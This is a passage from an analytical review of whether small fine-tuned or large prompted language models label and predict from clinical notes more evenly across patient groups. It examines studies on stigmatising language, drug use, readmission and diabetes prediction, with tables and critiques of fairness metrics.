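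The result still has some practical value. Given the same edits, the fine-tuned models changed their labels less often, and a hospital has reason to prefer a model whose output depends less on phrasing, whatever the cause. But the fine-tuned 3-billion-parameter model still changed one label in ten when GPT-4 added a patient's race and gender.

### A later comparison on real notes

The closest follow-up, *Spurious Correlations and Beyond* (Sakib, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), measured errors instead of flips in how models label drug use. It used the social history sections of real patients' notes from MIMIC. It counted a false positive when a model labelled someone a current or past drug user but the reference label was "none" or "unknown". It compared a fine-tuned Llama model of 8 billion parameters with prompted models of 70 and 72 billion.

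Among patients whose notes recorded alcohol use, the 8-billion-parameter model had a false positive rate of 73.1% before fine-tuning and 32.4% after. The 70-billion-parameter Llama had a rate of 66.2% with no examples and 48.3% with three. The 8-billion-parameter result is better evidence for the training argument than the Boston experiment, because it compares the same model before and after fine-tuning. Without fine-tuning, the models apparently treated drinking as a sign of drug use, and training on labelled examples made the smaller one do so less.

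Mentions of alcohol caused false positives in both models. Deleting the mentions lowered the large model's false positive rate from 66.2% to 55.2% and the fine-tuned model's from 32.4% to 26.9%, a drop of about 17% of the starting value in each case. The fine-tuned model produced far fewer false positives, but mentions of alcohol accounted for a similar share of them.

The gap between men and women also survived training:

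| Notes recording | Model | False positives, women | False positives, men | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol use | Llama 70B, no examples | 53.7% | 71.2% | 17.5 |
| Alcohol use | Llama 70B, three examples | 36.6% | 52.9% | 16.3 |
| Alcohol use | Qwen 72B, three examples | 68.3% | 60.6% | −7.7 |
| Alcohol use | Llama 8B, fine-tuned | 22.0% | 36.5% | 14.6 |
| Smoking | Llama 70B, no examples | 50.9% | 66.7% | 15.8 |
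| Smoking | Llama 70B, three examples | 28.1% | 41.0% | 12.9 |
| Smoking | Qwen 72B, three examples | 49.1% | 55.2% | 6.1 |
| Smoking | Llama 8B, fine-tuned | 24.6% | 42.9% | 18.3 |

The fine-tuned model had the lowest error rates for women in every comparison here, and for men in the alcohol notes. Its gap between women and men was slightly smaller than the large Llama's in the alcohol notes and slightly larger in the smoking notes. Qwen had the smallest gaps, but fairness would be a poor reason to choose it because it wrongly labelled about half or more of the patients in each group as drug users.

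These gaps are based on few patients. The percentages imply that the fine-tuned model wrongly flagged 9 of 41 women and 38 of 104 men in the alcohol notes, so six more errors among the women would have closed the gap. Sakib and colleagues suggest that the models used gender as a cue, but they didn't test this by swapping the patients' gender in the notes. The gaps may instead arise because clinicians describe men's and women's habits in different words.

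Prompting could also achieve most of what fine-tuning did. When the researchers told the 70-billion-parameter model to reason step by step, its false positive rate fell to 33.8% in the alcohol notes and 25.9% in the smoking notes, compared with 32.4% and 36.4% for the fine-tuned model. A fine-tuned model's advantage over a simply prompted model may therefore disappear when the prompt is improved, and the Boston experiment used fairly simple prompts.

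### Small models trained on hospital notes

Much of the wider support for small models concerns accuracy. In *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023), Eric Lehman and others found that clinical models of 345 million parameters substantially outperformed large models prompted with examples. *Fine-Tune, Don't Prompt, Your Language Model to Identify Biased Language* (2026) also supports fine-tuning, on a task closer to the subject of bias. It compares fine-tuning with prompting for finding biased wording in clinical notes.

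Lehman's (2024) MIT doctoral thesis, *Practical Considerations For the Deployment of Clinical NLP Systems*, covers both accuracy and bias. The bias chapter tested GPT-4 on writing patient cases for medical teaching, suggesting diagnoses and treatments, and judging patients, for example whether they were being dishonest. It found that prompted models "can propagate, or even amplify, harmful societal biases". The accuracy chapter compared 12 models, from 220 million to 175 billion parameters, on three clinical tasks, and the results again favoured small specialised models.

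The thesis doesn't show that a small clinical model would be both more accurate and less biased, because Lehman ran the bias tests on GPT-4 and compared small and large models only on accuracy. Inventing a typical patient also leaves far more room for stereotypes than finding a stated fact in a note. The thesis gives good reason to worry about prompted models in medicine, but it doesn't show how much of that worry applies to labelling.

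Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) at NYU Langone Health, a hospital system in New York, make a case for a small model in *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations*. They built Lang1, whose main version has 1 billion parameters, and tested it on five tasks: predicting readmission, death in hospital, length of stay and refused insurance claims, and estimating a patient's burden of chronic illness. Most of these are predictions, so the results bear only indirectly on extraction.

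They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve, where 50% is no better than guessing and 100% is perfect ranking:

| Model | Parameters | How used | Average over five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lang1 | 1 billion | Fine-tuned | 85.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama | 70 billion | Fine-tuned | 80.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | Prompted | 72.5% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | Fine-tuned | 72.4% |
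| GPT-4o | Not public | Prompted | 59.5% |

Small size and fine-tuning were not enough on their own to beat prompted DeepSeek R1. Fine-tuned Llama 3.2, which has as many parameters as Lang1, only equalled it. Lang1's advantage over Llama 3.2 probably came from pretraining on NYU's own notes. GPT-4o's score is approximate, because the researchers couldn't see its probabilities and estimated them by asking each question ten times. DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o are well behind the best models of late 2026.

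Lang1 was also trained on web text. Its developers drew about half of its pretraining text from general sources, so it had plenty of opportunity to learn the same associations as a large model. If it is less biased, the reason can't be that its training data contained no prejudiced text.

Jiang and colleagues tested Lang1's readmission predictions across subgroups defined by age, sex, race, ethnicity, borough and whether the patient was a child. They report that it did better than chance in every subgroup, with moderate variation between them. That is a low standard, since a model could score 85% in one group and 55% in another and still meet it. They also found that Lang1's probabilities matched actual outcomes well overall, but this doesn't establish that they matched in each group. They give no comparable subgroup results for DeepSeek R1 or GPT-4o, so the study can't show which type of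 model had the smaller gaps.

They describe the variation as consistent with that of NYUTron, their earlier BERT-type model with 109 million parameters. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Health system-scale language models are all-purpose prediction engines*, fine-tuned NYUTron on the same kinds of task and found that its performance varied with patients' demographics. It predicted readmission best for patients aged 10 to 40 and worst for those in their eighties. Among the five largest racial groups, it did best for Chinese patients and worst for Black patients, although the differences were mild.

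Older patients formed the largest age group in the test, so a shortage of them doesn't explain the decline in performance with age. Older people tend to have more illnesses at once, which may make their readmissions harder for any model to predict. NYUTron's results show that a small model trained on a hospital's own notes can perform worse for some patient groups than others. Judging whether those gaps are unusually big would require testing a large model on the same patients.

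### Audits of newer large models

Nobody appears to have repeated the Boston comparison with large models from 2025 or 2026. Researchers have tested newer models for sensitivity to demographic details but have not compared them with a small fine-tuned model.

The largest of these tests concerns emergency triage, where staff decide how urgently a patient needs care. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) built 18,714 case descriptions from MIMIC emergency records and collected 374,275 urgency ratings from five models, including Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1. They concluded that equal results between groups and stable answers in counterfactual tests are different properties. They also found that the effect of prompts meant to reduce bias depended on the model. This is a reason for caution in ranking two types of model by flip rate alone.

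The exam-question test by Purkayastha and colleagues, which had no neutral control, complicates the view that specialised training helps. MedGemma, a medical model with 27 billion parameters, changed 16.0% of its answers, the fewest of the six models. OpenBioLLM, also a medical model and the smallest of the six at 8 billion parameters, changed the most. However, the researchers prompted all six models, so the test did not measure the effect of fine-tuning on a labelling task.

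Saravi, Winkler and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models*, tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 705 dental X-rays. They paired each image with ten combinations of race and sex and two controls. All three models shifted their recommendations, but the average shift was less than 6% of one step on scales such as treatment urgency or invasiveness. The models differed from one another far more than this, and their agreement on the diagnosis was close to chance.

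The two control prompts are the most useful part of Saravi and colleagues' study for anyone testing text models. One gave the patient's sex and race as "Not stated", and the other left those fields out. Neither contained any demographic information, but some models still gave different outputs for the two. The study didn't measure whether the recommendations were correct, so Saravi and colleagues describe their finding as sensitivity to demographic cues rather than clinical bias. Their results come from images and treatment advice, so they are weak evidence of how often the same models would change a label on a written note.

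These audits support the claim that large general-purpose models still respond to a patient's stated race or sex. The argument also depends on small fine-tuned models responding less, which can be shown only by running both types on the same test. Guevara and colleagues published their sentence pairs, so their test would be easy to repeat. A repeat could add BERT, Flan-T5 before fine-tuning and a current large model, give every model a "none" option, and insert "left-handed" into the same sentences as a control.

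## The case that large prompted models treat groups more evenly

People who expect large prompted models to be fairer argue that these models are less exposed to imbalances in a hospital's own notes. A fine-tuned model learns from a few thousand local examples, in which some groups of patients are scarce and some labels are more common in one group than in another. A prompted model is given at most a handful of those examples. However, fine-tuning on local notes may also weaken prejudices that a model learned from the web.

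Three research teams have given reasons why large prompted models might treat groups more evenly than fine-tuned ones. Chen and colleagues wrote that fine-tuning aims for the best overall performance, which favours the groups with the most examples. In *Large language models are less effective at clinical prediction tasks*, Brown, Yan and colleagues (2025) expected a locally trained model to be the least fair because it would absorb any bias in the hospital's data. In *ClinicRealm*, Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2026) suggested that fine-tuned language models pick up accidental links between patients' demographics and their outcomes. A prompted model still has the associations it learned from the web, so the argument holds only if those associations distort its error rates less than local training would.

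### How local data could produce a gap

Training lowers the average loss over all the examples, and each group counts in proportion to its size:

total loss = Σ (n_g / N) × L_g

Here *n_g* is the number of examples from group *g*, *N* is the total number of examples, and *L_g* is the average loss in group *g*. In the data that Chen and colleagues used, 3,205 of the 5,043 sentences were about white patients and 125 were about Asian patients. Lowering the average loss by 0.01 for white patients therefore reduces the overall loss about as much as lowering it by 0.26 for Asian patients.

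When a small model is fine-tuned mostly on sentences about white patients, the imbalance matters if clinicians write about other patients differently and the model can only gain accuracy on one group by losing it on another. If clinicians write about both groups in the same way, the imbalance does no harm, because what the model learns from sentences about white patients also applies to the others.

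A gap can also arise when a label is more common in one group than another. Annotators marked 72% of the sentences about patients aged 26 to 50 as stigmatising, but only 55% of those about patients over 75. A model could improve its overall accuracy by treating a phrase such as "nursing home resident" as a sign that a sentence is probably neutral. If it learned the whole difference between the two age groups and gave a stigmatising sentence about a younger patient a probability of 0.60, it would give the same wording about an older patient 0.41. This is below the usual cut-off of 0.5, so the model would miss the sentence. A prompted model has not seen how often the label occurs in each age group, so it has less opportunity to learn this shortcut.

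### Finding stigmatising language in Boston notes

Chen and colleagues tested the argument on sentences from 4,710 discharge summaries in MIMIC-IV. Each sentence contained a word that is often stigmatising, such as "agitated", which might be a plain description of a symptom in one note and a complaint about the patient in another. Annotators had judged whether the word was stigmatising in that context, and the models had to make the same judgement.

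The researchers fine-tuned five BERT-type models on 3,543 sentences, used 500 more to choose the training settings and tested the models on another 1,000. They repeated this with ten random splits of the data. They also prompted five models: Llama 3 and a medical version of it (8 billion parameters each), Gemma 2 (9 billion), Mistral (7 billion) and Flan-T5 large (780 million). They chose models they could run themselves because the terms of use for MIMIC-IV kept them from sending the notes to GPT-4 or Claude.

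The wording of the prompt made a large difference. With a simple yes-or-no question and no examples, the five prompted models had an average F1 score of 0.746. A longer prompt raised it to 0.838 by listing five signs of stigmatising language, such as doubting the patient's word, and pointing out the suspect word in the sentence. The best results with this prompt came close to those of fine-tuning:

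| Model | How used | Labelled examples | F1 score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (BERT-type) | Fine-tuned | 3,543 | 0.931 | 94.5% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | Prompted | 32 | 0.901 | 87.7% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | Prompted | 8 | 0.874 | 84.3% |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | Prompted | 0 | 0.858 | 83.5% |
| Flan-T5 large, 780 million | Prompted | 32 | 0.842 | 82.8% |

For each model, the researchers then found the largest gap by sex, by age and by race. These are the averages over the five models in each row:

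| Approach | Sensitivity gap: sex | Age | Race | False positive rate gap: sex | Age | Race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | 0.037 | 0.077 | 0.046 | 0.026 | 0.027 | 0.031 |
| Prompted, no examples | 0.005 | 0.008 | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.013 | 0.012 |
| Prompted, 8 examples | 0.006 | 0.008 | 0.013 | 0.005 | 0.015 | 0.012 |
| Prompted, 16 examples | 0.007 | 0.006 | 0.009 | 0.007 | 0.016 | 0.013 |
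| Prompted, 32 examples | 0.006 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.008 | 0.014 | 0.011 |

Every fine-tuned model had a larger sensitivity gap than every prompted model for sex, race and age. The same was true of false positive rates for sex and race, but not for age. RoBERTa, the most accurate model, had the largest gap in the experiment, a difference of 0.108 in sensitivity between one age group and the median.

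These are the clearest results in favour of prompting, provided that the gaps are too large to be due to chance in the smaller groups. They are weak evidence about the effect of model size, because Flan-T5 large has fewer than a billion parameters, yet with no examples in the prompt its sensitivity gaps were only 0.002 for sex, 0.004 for age and 0.008 for race. The experiment therefore compares prompting with training, and the prompted models happened to be bigger.

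### Whether scarce groups explain the result

Chen and colleagues attribute the fine-tuned models' larger gaps to groups that were scarce in the training data. Scarcity cannot be the whole explanation, because men and women were almost equally common (2,600 and 2,443 sentences). The fine-tuned models' sensitivity still differed between the sexes by an average of 0.037, several times the gap for the prompted models.

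Differences in label frequency fit the results a little better. Annotators marked 67% of sentences about men and 62% of those about women as stigmatising. This difference was smaller than those by age or race, and the fine-tuned models also had their smallest gaps by sex. But label frequency varied about as much by race as by age, from roughly 55% to 72% in both cases, while the sensitivity gap was much larger by age.

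A direct test would be to fine-tune the same models on a sample with equal numbers from each group, or with the same share of stigmatising sentences in each, and see whether the gaps shrank. The researchers did neither. They also didn't fine-tune Llama 3 on the 3,543 sentences, which would have shown whether training alone widens a model's gaps. The two sets of models differ in their design, pretraining and instructions, as well as in whether they learned from local labels.

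Some of the published accuracy figures also appear inconsistent with the reported precision and sensitivity. If stigmatising sentences are the positive class and make up 64% of the test set, RoBERTa's precision of 0.950 and sensitivity of 0.913 imply an accuracy of 91.3%, not the reported 94.5%. Counting neutral sentences as positive gives 95.2%, which is closer, and it also gives a closer match for the other four fine-tuned models. The best prompted model's figures fit the usual definition, with stigmatising sentences as positive.

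The researchers may therefore have scored the two types of model on opposite classes. If so, the fine-tuned models' "sensitivity" gaps are gaps in false alarms, and their "false positive rate" gaps are gaps in missed cases. Prompted models would still treat groups more evenly, because both fine-tuned averages are larger than all of the prompted ones for each characteristic. But a hospital would interpret RoBERTa's gap of 0.108 differently, as too many or too few false alarms in one age group rather than a difference in how much stigmatising language the model found.

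### More even, but with more false alarms

The two best models differed more in error rate than their F1 scores of 0.931 and 0.901 suggest. RoBERTa mislabelled 5.5% of the test sentences, compared with 12.3% for Llama 3. Most of Llama 3's extra mistakes were false alarms. Its published precision and sensitivity imply that it flagged about a quarter of the neutral sentences, compared with about 9% for RoBERTa under either definition of the positive class.

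A group with a relatively high false positive rate under RoBERTa could therefore still have a lower rate than it would under Llama 3. Even if the gap of 0.108 is a gap in false positive rates, RoBERTa's rate in its worst age group would be roughly 20%, while Llama 3's rates were more even but all close to 25%. If the hospital's main concern is that clinicians will ignore a tool that keeps flagging harmless sentences, RoBERTa is the better choice for everyone, despite its less even rates.

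Missed cases are harder to compare. Llama 3 found about 94% of the stigmatising sentences. RoBERTa found 91% if the published figures use the usual definition, and about 97% if they treat neutral sentences as the positive class. If the 91% figure is correct, a hospital that wanted to remove as much stigmatising language as possible would have good reason to choose Llama 3, and its smaller gaps between groups would be a further advantage.

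### Why a weak model can look fair

Brown and colleagues found a more extreme version of the same trade-off in structured records, with fields such as age, race, pulse and number of earlier hospital stays, instead of clinical notes. One task was to predict whether a patient at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee would go home within 24 hours. The other, using MIMIC-IV, was to predict whether an emergency patient would move to intensive care within 24 hours.

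They compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with gradient-boosted trees, a standard method that adds up the results of many small decision trees. The trees learned from each hospital's records, while the GPT models received one patient's fields in a prompt, sometimes with five similar patients as examples. This table gives the area under the ROC curve (50% is chance):

| Model | Going home within 24 hours | Intensive care within 24 hours |
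|---|---|---|
| Gradient-boosted trees | 84.7% | 89.4% |
| GPT-4, five examples | 63.8% | 61.0% |
| GPT-4, no examples | 62.9% | 60.2% |
| GPT-3.5, no examples | 53.7% | 51.7% |

The researchers divided patients in two by race (white or not), age (under 50 or not) and sex. They measured fairness by the difference in the rate of positive labels, which demographic parity requires to be zero, and by a combined measure based on equalised odds:

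average absolute odds difference = ½ |difference in false positive rate| + ½ |difference in sensitivity|

The comparison of GPT-4 with the trees covered two measures, three characteristics and two datasets, for a total of 12 results. GPT-4 was fairer in all 12 when its prompt contained no examples, and in 10 when it did. Brown and colleagues called these differences statistically significant, but their test treated 30 resamplings of the same predictions as independent evidence.

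A model that guesses would also have done well. Suppose the hospital in the earlier transport example replaced its model with software that ignores the notes and flags 30% of them at random:

| Measure | Original model | Random flags |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, group A | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| Sensitivity, group B | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| False positive rate, both groups | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Average absolute odds difference | 0.075 | 0 |
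| Difference in rate of positive labels | 0.095 | 0 |
| Transport problems found in group B | 14 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| False alarms in group B | 9 of 180 | 54 of 180 |

The random flags are perfectly fair on both measures, but they leave group B much worse off, with eight more missed problems and 45 more false alarms.

Most weak models are somewhere between these two. Suppose the software keeps the original model's label for a share λ of the notes and flags the rest at random. In each group:

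new sensitivity = λ × original sensitivity + (1 − λ) × 0.30

The second term is the same for both groups, so subtracting one sensitivity from the other cancels it and leaves a gap λ times the old one. When λ is 0.25, the gap falls from 0.15 to about 0.04, but the software is still as biased as the original model on the notes where it uses that model.

For yes-or-no labels, the area under the ROC curve is ½ + ½(sensitivity − false positive rate), so its distance above 50% shrinks by the same factor. In the intensive care task, GPT-4 was 10.2 points above chance and the trees were 39.4 points above, a ratio of 0.26. In the other task the ratio was 0.37. If GPT-4 had been a noisy copy of the trees, with the same bias, its gaps would have been roughly a quarter to just over a third of theirs, and it would probably have had the smaller gap in most or all of the 12 comparisons. Counting how often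 GPT-4 had the smaller gap therefore can't show that it treated patients more evenly for any reason other than its weak predictions.

Brown and colleagues raise much the same objection to their own result, writing that apparent fairness would hardly justify using a model that predicts so poorly. But weak predictions don't guarantee small gaps between groups. GPT-3.5 was closer to chance than GPT-4, but it was fairer than the trees in only 6 of the 12 comparisons. If age had little to do with the outcome, a model that flagged everyone over 50 and nobody else would be close to chance and still have the largest possible gap between the two age groups.

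Another of their experiments suggests that GPT-4 did rely on demographic details. When they removed these details from the intensive care records, GPT-4 with examples fell from 61.0% to 53.0%, while GPT-4 without examples hardly changed and the trees stayed at 89.4%. So although GPT-4 had smaller gaps between groups, the version with examples depended more on demographic details than the trees did. The trees may have lost nothing because other fields in the record revealed similar information.

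The objection is much weaker against the results of Chen and colleagues, whose prompted models were far from chance. Llama 3's sensitivity minus its false positive rate was about four-fifths of RoBERTa's, so noise alone would have shrunk the gaps by about a fifth. But Llama 3's sensitivity gaps were only 6% as large as RoBERTa's for sex and age, and 27% as large for race. Allowing for a possible swap of classes raises these figures to at most 43%, so something other than weak performance must account for most of the difference.

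### A benchmark with newer models

Zhu and colleagues tested more recent large models. Their benchmark covers 15 large language models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, along with five BERT-type models and 11 conventional methods for structured records. On notes, the best large models, prompted without examples, predicted better than the best fine-tuned BERT-type model, the 345-million-parameter GatorTron. The table again gives the area under the ROC curve. GatorTron's figures for discharge summaries are from an earlier version of the paper, whose test set had the same numbers of patients and outcomes.

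| Task | Best prompted model | Its result | GatorTron, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital, from the first 24 hours of notes | DeepSeek-R1 | 90.8% | 88.0% |
| Death in hospital, from the discharge summary | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 97.9% | 91.5% |
| Readmission within 30 days, from the discharge summary | o3-mini-high | 87.6% | 76.0% |

The second task is closer to extracting the outcome from the text than to predicting it, because clinicians write the discharge summary after the outcome. The researchers removed words such as "expired" and "deceased", but a summary can reveal a death in many other ways.

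These results weaken the claim that prompted models look fair only because they predict badly. GPT-4's 60% on structured records in 2025 is a poor guide to how well newer models handle notes. But the fine-tuned models could process at most 512 tokens, or word pieces, while the prompted models could process 8,192. A discharge summary is often much longer than 512 tokens, so GatorTron may have performed worse because it never received the end of the note.

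The earlier version of the paper offers some support for this. Gemma 3, with only 4 billion parameters, scored 96.6% for death and 85.2% for readmission when prompted with the longer text, well ahead of GatorTron. Qwen 2.5, with 7 billion, did about equally well whether fine-tuned on the short text or prompted with the long one. Among the larger models, GPT-4o only matched GatorTron on readmission, at about 76%, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 58%.

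Zhu and colleagues also compared the models by age, gender and race, and reported four findings:

- The best large models, prompted without examples, were generally fairer than many conventional models.
- Conventional models trained on all the data sometimes amplified biases in it, especially by age and gender.
- Fine-tuning a language model occasionally created gaps or made them worse.
- Better prompts, including ones with examples, often made the results both more accurate and more even.

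The main text describes all four findings in words and puts the numbers in a supplement. "Generally", "sometimes" and "occasionally" could describe anything from a consistent pattern to a few cases, so the findings are more informative about the direction of the differences than about their size.

Only the third finding bears directly on small fine-tuned models that read notes. The conventional models in the first two used structured records, as did the experiments that compared prompts. On those records, the large models predicted less well than the best conventional ones. For death in hospital, GPT-5 scored 81.3% and a specialised model called AdaCare scored 94.3%. For readmission, GPT-5 scored 65.7% and the best conventional model scored 82.5%. By the same rough calculation as for GPT-4, noise alone would shrink GPT-5's gaps to about 71% of the conventional model's in the first task and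 48% in the second. Part of the first finding may therefore be another case of weaker models looking fairer.

The two fairness measures used are a further problem. Equal opportunity compares sensitivity between groups, but the test set for discharge summaries had only 200 patients, of whom 17 died. If eight of those 17 were women, missing one more death would lower the sensitivity for women by 12.5 percentage points. Disparate impact is the ratio between two groups' rates of positive labels. Like demographic parity, it penalizes even a perfect predictor when the outcome is more common in one group. Death in hospital is more common among older patients, so a model that underestimated their risk would come closer to passing than a perfect predictor would.

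### Kidney stones in emergency reports

Another study used real clinical text for a task closer to extraction. In *Large language models improve the identification of emergency department visits*, Bejan, Reed and colleagues (2025) asked models to decide from emergency department reports whether kidney stones had caused the visit. Human annotators supplied the reference labels. GPT-4 had an F1 score, averaged over the classes, of 0.833, compared with 0.796 for GPT-3.5 and 0.71 for diagnostic codes alone.

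The researchers found no racial or gender disparities in GPT-4's results, but GPT-3.5 handled differences in race poorly. GPT-4 was also the most accurate model, so weak performance doesn't explain its even results. But the two prompted models, both from the same developer, differed in fairness on the same reports, so prompting alone doesn't ensure equal treatment.

Bejan and colleagues also found that the models were more accurate when the prompt included the patient's demographic details and disease history. GPT-4 could apparently use this information without producing unequal error rates across groups, so some of its labels might still have changed in a counterfactual test on the same reports.

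The study compared the GPT models with Llama 2 and with conventional methods such as logistic regression, but not with a fine-tuned BERT-type model. Its results are therefore evidence that a large prompted model can have small gaps between groups on clinical text, but they do not show whether a small fine-tuned model would have had larger gaps on the same reports.

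## The case that the task and the records matter more than the type of model

Some gaps between patient groups may come from the notes themselves. If clinicians write less about some patients, or describe their problems indirectly or in different words, any reader will make more mistakes about those patients. Fine-tuned and prompted models would then have similar gaps on the same notes. A gap could also change direction between hospitals or tasks, because clinicians' habits differ.

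Clinicians seem to document patients unequally. *Artificial intelligence for symptom assessment and patient-reported outcomes in neuro-oncology*, a review about patients with brain tumours, reports that bias affects how clinicians record the burden of symptoms. Chaturvedi and colleagues suggest that biased documentation, along with a small sample, may explain why their best system did poorly for Asian patients.

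### Plain and indirect wording

Suppose clinicians state a share *q* of one group's transport problems plainly ("no car") and the rest indirectly ("relies on church van"). If a model finds a share *a* of the plain mentions and a share *b* of the indirect ones, then:

sensitivity = *q* × *a* + (1 − *q*) × *b*

gap between groups A and B = (*q*_A − *q*_B) × (*a* − *b*)

Suppose *q*, the share of mentions that are plainly worded, is 0.9 in group A and 0.6 in group B. A model that finds 95% of plain mentions and 50% of indirect ones has a sensitivity of 0.905 in group A and 0.77 in group B, a gap of 0.135. A model that finds the same share of plain mentions but 80% of indirect ones has a gap of 0.045. Both models do worse for group B because its notes have fewer plain mentions, but the size of the gap also depends on the share of indirect mentions each model finds.

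Facts missing from a note matter less for extraction, because an annotator reading the same note as the model will also label it negative. They can still cause errors in prediction.

Researchers could test this explanation by marking whether each true mention is worded plainly or indirectly, then comparing groups within each category. If wording fully explained the gap between groups, the gap would disappear in this comparison. None of the studies below did this, so their evidence for unequal documentation is indirect.

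### Four systems at two hospitals

Chaturvedi and colleagues ran four systems on notes from a private US hospital collection and from MIMIC-IV to predict which patients would later be diagnosed with type 2 diabetes. The test set from the private collection had 712 patients, of whom 356 later had diabetes, and the one from MIMIC-IV had 291, of whom 147 did. They matched the patients with and without diabetes by age, sex and race.

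- HiTGNN is a graph network. It extracts events such as symptoms, tests and treatments from each note, links them by their order in time, and combines the information about each event with that of its neighbours. It then processes the patient's visits in sequence.
- CLSTM uses the extracted events without those links. A convolutional network looks for patterns among the events in a note, and a recurrent network combines the notes in order.
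- REVEAL prompts Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, for ten predictions with explanations. A fine-tuned Llama with 1 billion parameters scores how credible each one is, and the highest-scoring predictions decide the answer by majority vote.
- Fine-tuned Llama 3.2, with 1 billion parameters, outputs only "true" or "false".

This table gives each group's sensitivity minus that of all other patients, so a negative number means the system missed a larger share of that group's cases. The private collection left out Asian patients because there were few of them.

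| Group | Records | HiTGNN | CLSTM | REVEAL | Fine-tuned Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | Private hospital | 0 | 0 | +0.06 | +0.06 |
| Women | MIMIC-IV | +0.12 | +0.20 | −0.10 | +0.19 |
| Black | Private hospital | +0.08 | +0.08 | +0.08 | +0.06 |
| Black | MIMIC-IV | +0.05 | +0.18 | −0.06 | +0.16 |
| White | Private hospital | 0 | +0.03 | −0.09 | −0.03 |
| White | MIMIC-IV | +0.04 | −0.06 | −0.01 | −0.05 |
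| Hispanic | Private hospital | −0.08 | −0.09 | 0 | +0.01 |
| Hispanic | MIMIC-IV | −0.03 | −0.06 | +0.15 | −0.05 |
| Asian | MIMIC-IV | −0.37 | −0.33 | −0.03 | −0.32 |

REVEAL's gaps for women and for Black patients reversed between the two sets of records. At the private hospital, it found a larger share of cases in each group than among other patients, but in MIMIC-IV it found a smaller share. The other three systems' gaps didn't reverse for either group, though their gaps in favour of women grew. In MIMIC-IV, these three systems therefore favoured women, while REVEAL favoured men.

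REVEAL's reversals may be due to chance. Its predictions on MIMIC-IV were barely better than guessing, since it flagged 36% of the patients who later had diabetes and 30% of those who did not. Even if half of the 147 cases were women, the 95% margin of error on its gap by sex would be about 0.16, more than the observed gap of 0.10.

The much larger gaps for Asian patients depend on very few people. The published figures are consistent with a group of only six Asian patients with diabetes, of whom REVEAL found two and each of the other systems found one. A single patient therefore separates a gap of 0.03 from gaps of over 0.30.

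The two hospitals are also hard to compare because the researchers trained separate versions of the systems on each set of records, so a gap may have changed because of the training notes, the test notes or both. The 8-billion-parameter Llama inside REVEAL avoids this problem, because nobody trained it on either hospital's notes. When the researchers prompted it alone, its gap for women went from +0.05 at the private hospital to −0.04 in MIMIC-IV, and its gap for Black patients went from +0.13 to −0.03. This is better evidence that the records matter, although both MIMIC-IV gaps are small enough to be due to chance.

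Changing the prompt affected the gap about as much as changing the hospital. In the runs above, the prompt gave Llama the patient's demographic details. Without them, its gap for Black patients in MIMIC-IV was −0.23 instead of −0.03, a difference of 0.20, compared with 0.16 between hospitals.

Chaturvedi and colleagues concluded from these results that the graph network was generally fairer and the systems based on large language models were less stable. Their data also support the view that records matter, but don't show that records matter more than the type of model.

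### Missed mentions in older patients' notes

Goodman-Meza and colleagues found a clearer gap in an extraction study from Sydney. They prompted eight models to find people who inject drugs in the discharge summaries of 859 patients with infections. One reviewer had read all the summaries and identified 149 such people. The researchers compared results between patient groups only for Llama 3.3, the model with the best average score across all the labels in the study.

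| Age | People who inject drugs | Found by Llama 3.3 | Sensitivity (95% interval) | Precision | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 52 | 121 | 107 | 0.884 (0.824–0.938) | 0.991 | 0.997 |
| 52 or over | 28 | 15 | 0.536 (0.333–0.714) | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Specificity is the share of actually negative notes that the model labels negative. Llama 3.3 produced only one false positive in the whole sample, so precision and specificity were almost perfect in both age groups. But it missed nearly half of the older people who inject drugs. The sample included only 28 of them, so the size of the gap between the age groups is uncertain, though chance is unlikely to explain all of it.

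The error analysis suggests a cause. Of the 27 people Llama 3.3 missed, 17 had a record of past injecting and 10 of current injecting, and the wording in their records was often subtle or indirect. Older patients may be more likely to have stopped injecting years ago. A doctor treating a leg infection might mention past injecting only in passing, but would probably record it more plainly if the patient had injected last week.

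Goodman-Meza and colleagues didn't report these errors by age, so the explanation remains a guess. Llama 3.3 missed 14 younger patients and 13 older ones. Seventeen of the missed mentions were of past injecting, so the number of older patients with such a mention could be anywhere from three to 13.

This result counts against the view that prompted models treat groups more evenly. The difference of 0.348 is more than three times the largest gap that Chen and colleagues found in any fine-tuned model, and an imbalance in local training data can't have caused it, because nobody trained Llama 3.3 on the hospital's notes. The model also didn't always do worse on the smaller groups. Sensitivity was higher for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander patients than for non-Indigenous patients (0.886 compared with 0.798), and higher for women than for men (0.854 compared with 0.802).

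But some of these errors were avoidable with the same notes. Two other prompted models, Mistral and a medical version of Llama 3, had F1 scores of 0.947 and 0.951 for injecting drug use, compared with 0.897 for Llama 3.3. To score 0.951, a model can miss at most about 14 of the 149 people, so the medical model must have found about half or more of the 27 that Llama 3.3 missed. The difference in F1 scores could be due to chance. Without an audit of the other models, nobody knows whether their gaps by age were smaller.

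### Audits of fine-tuned models

Three teams audited fine-tuned models on extraction tasks. Xie, Gallagher and colleagues (2023), in *Disparities and Algorithm Bias in Natural Language Processing of Epilepsy Outcomes*, checked a model that identifies whether a patient has had a seizure since the last visit. Trujeque, Simonetti and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Processing Identification of Nonprescribed Fentanyl Use in Electronic Health Records*, studied notes from the US veterans' health service. *Comparison of Large Language Models Versus Traditional Information Extraction Methods* (2024) covered symptoms of COVID-19 and long COVID.

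| Task | Fine-tuned model | Groups compared | Largest gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
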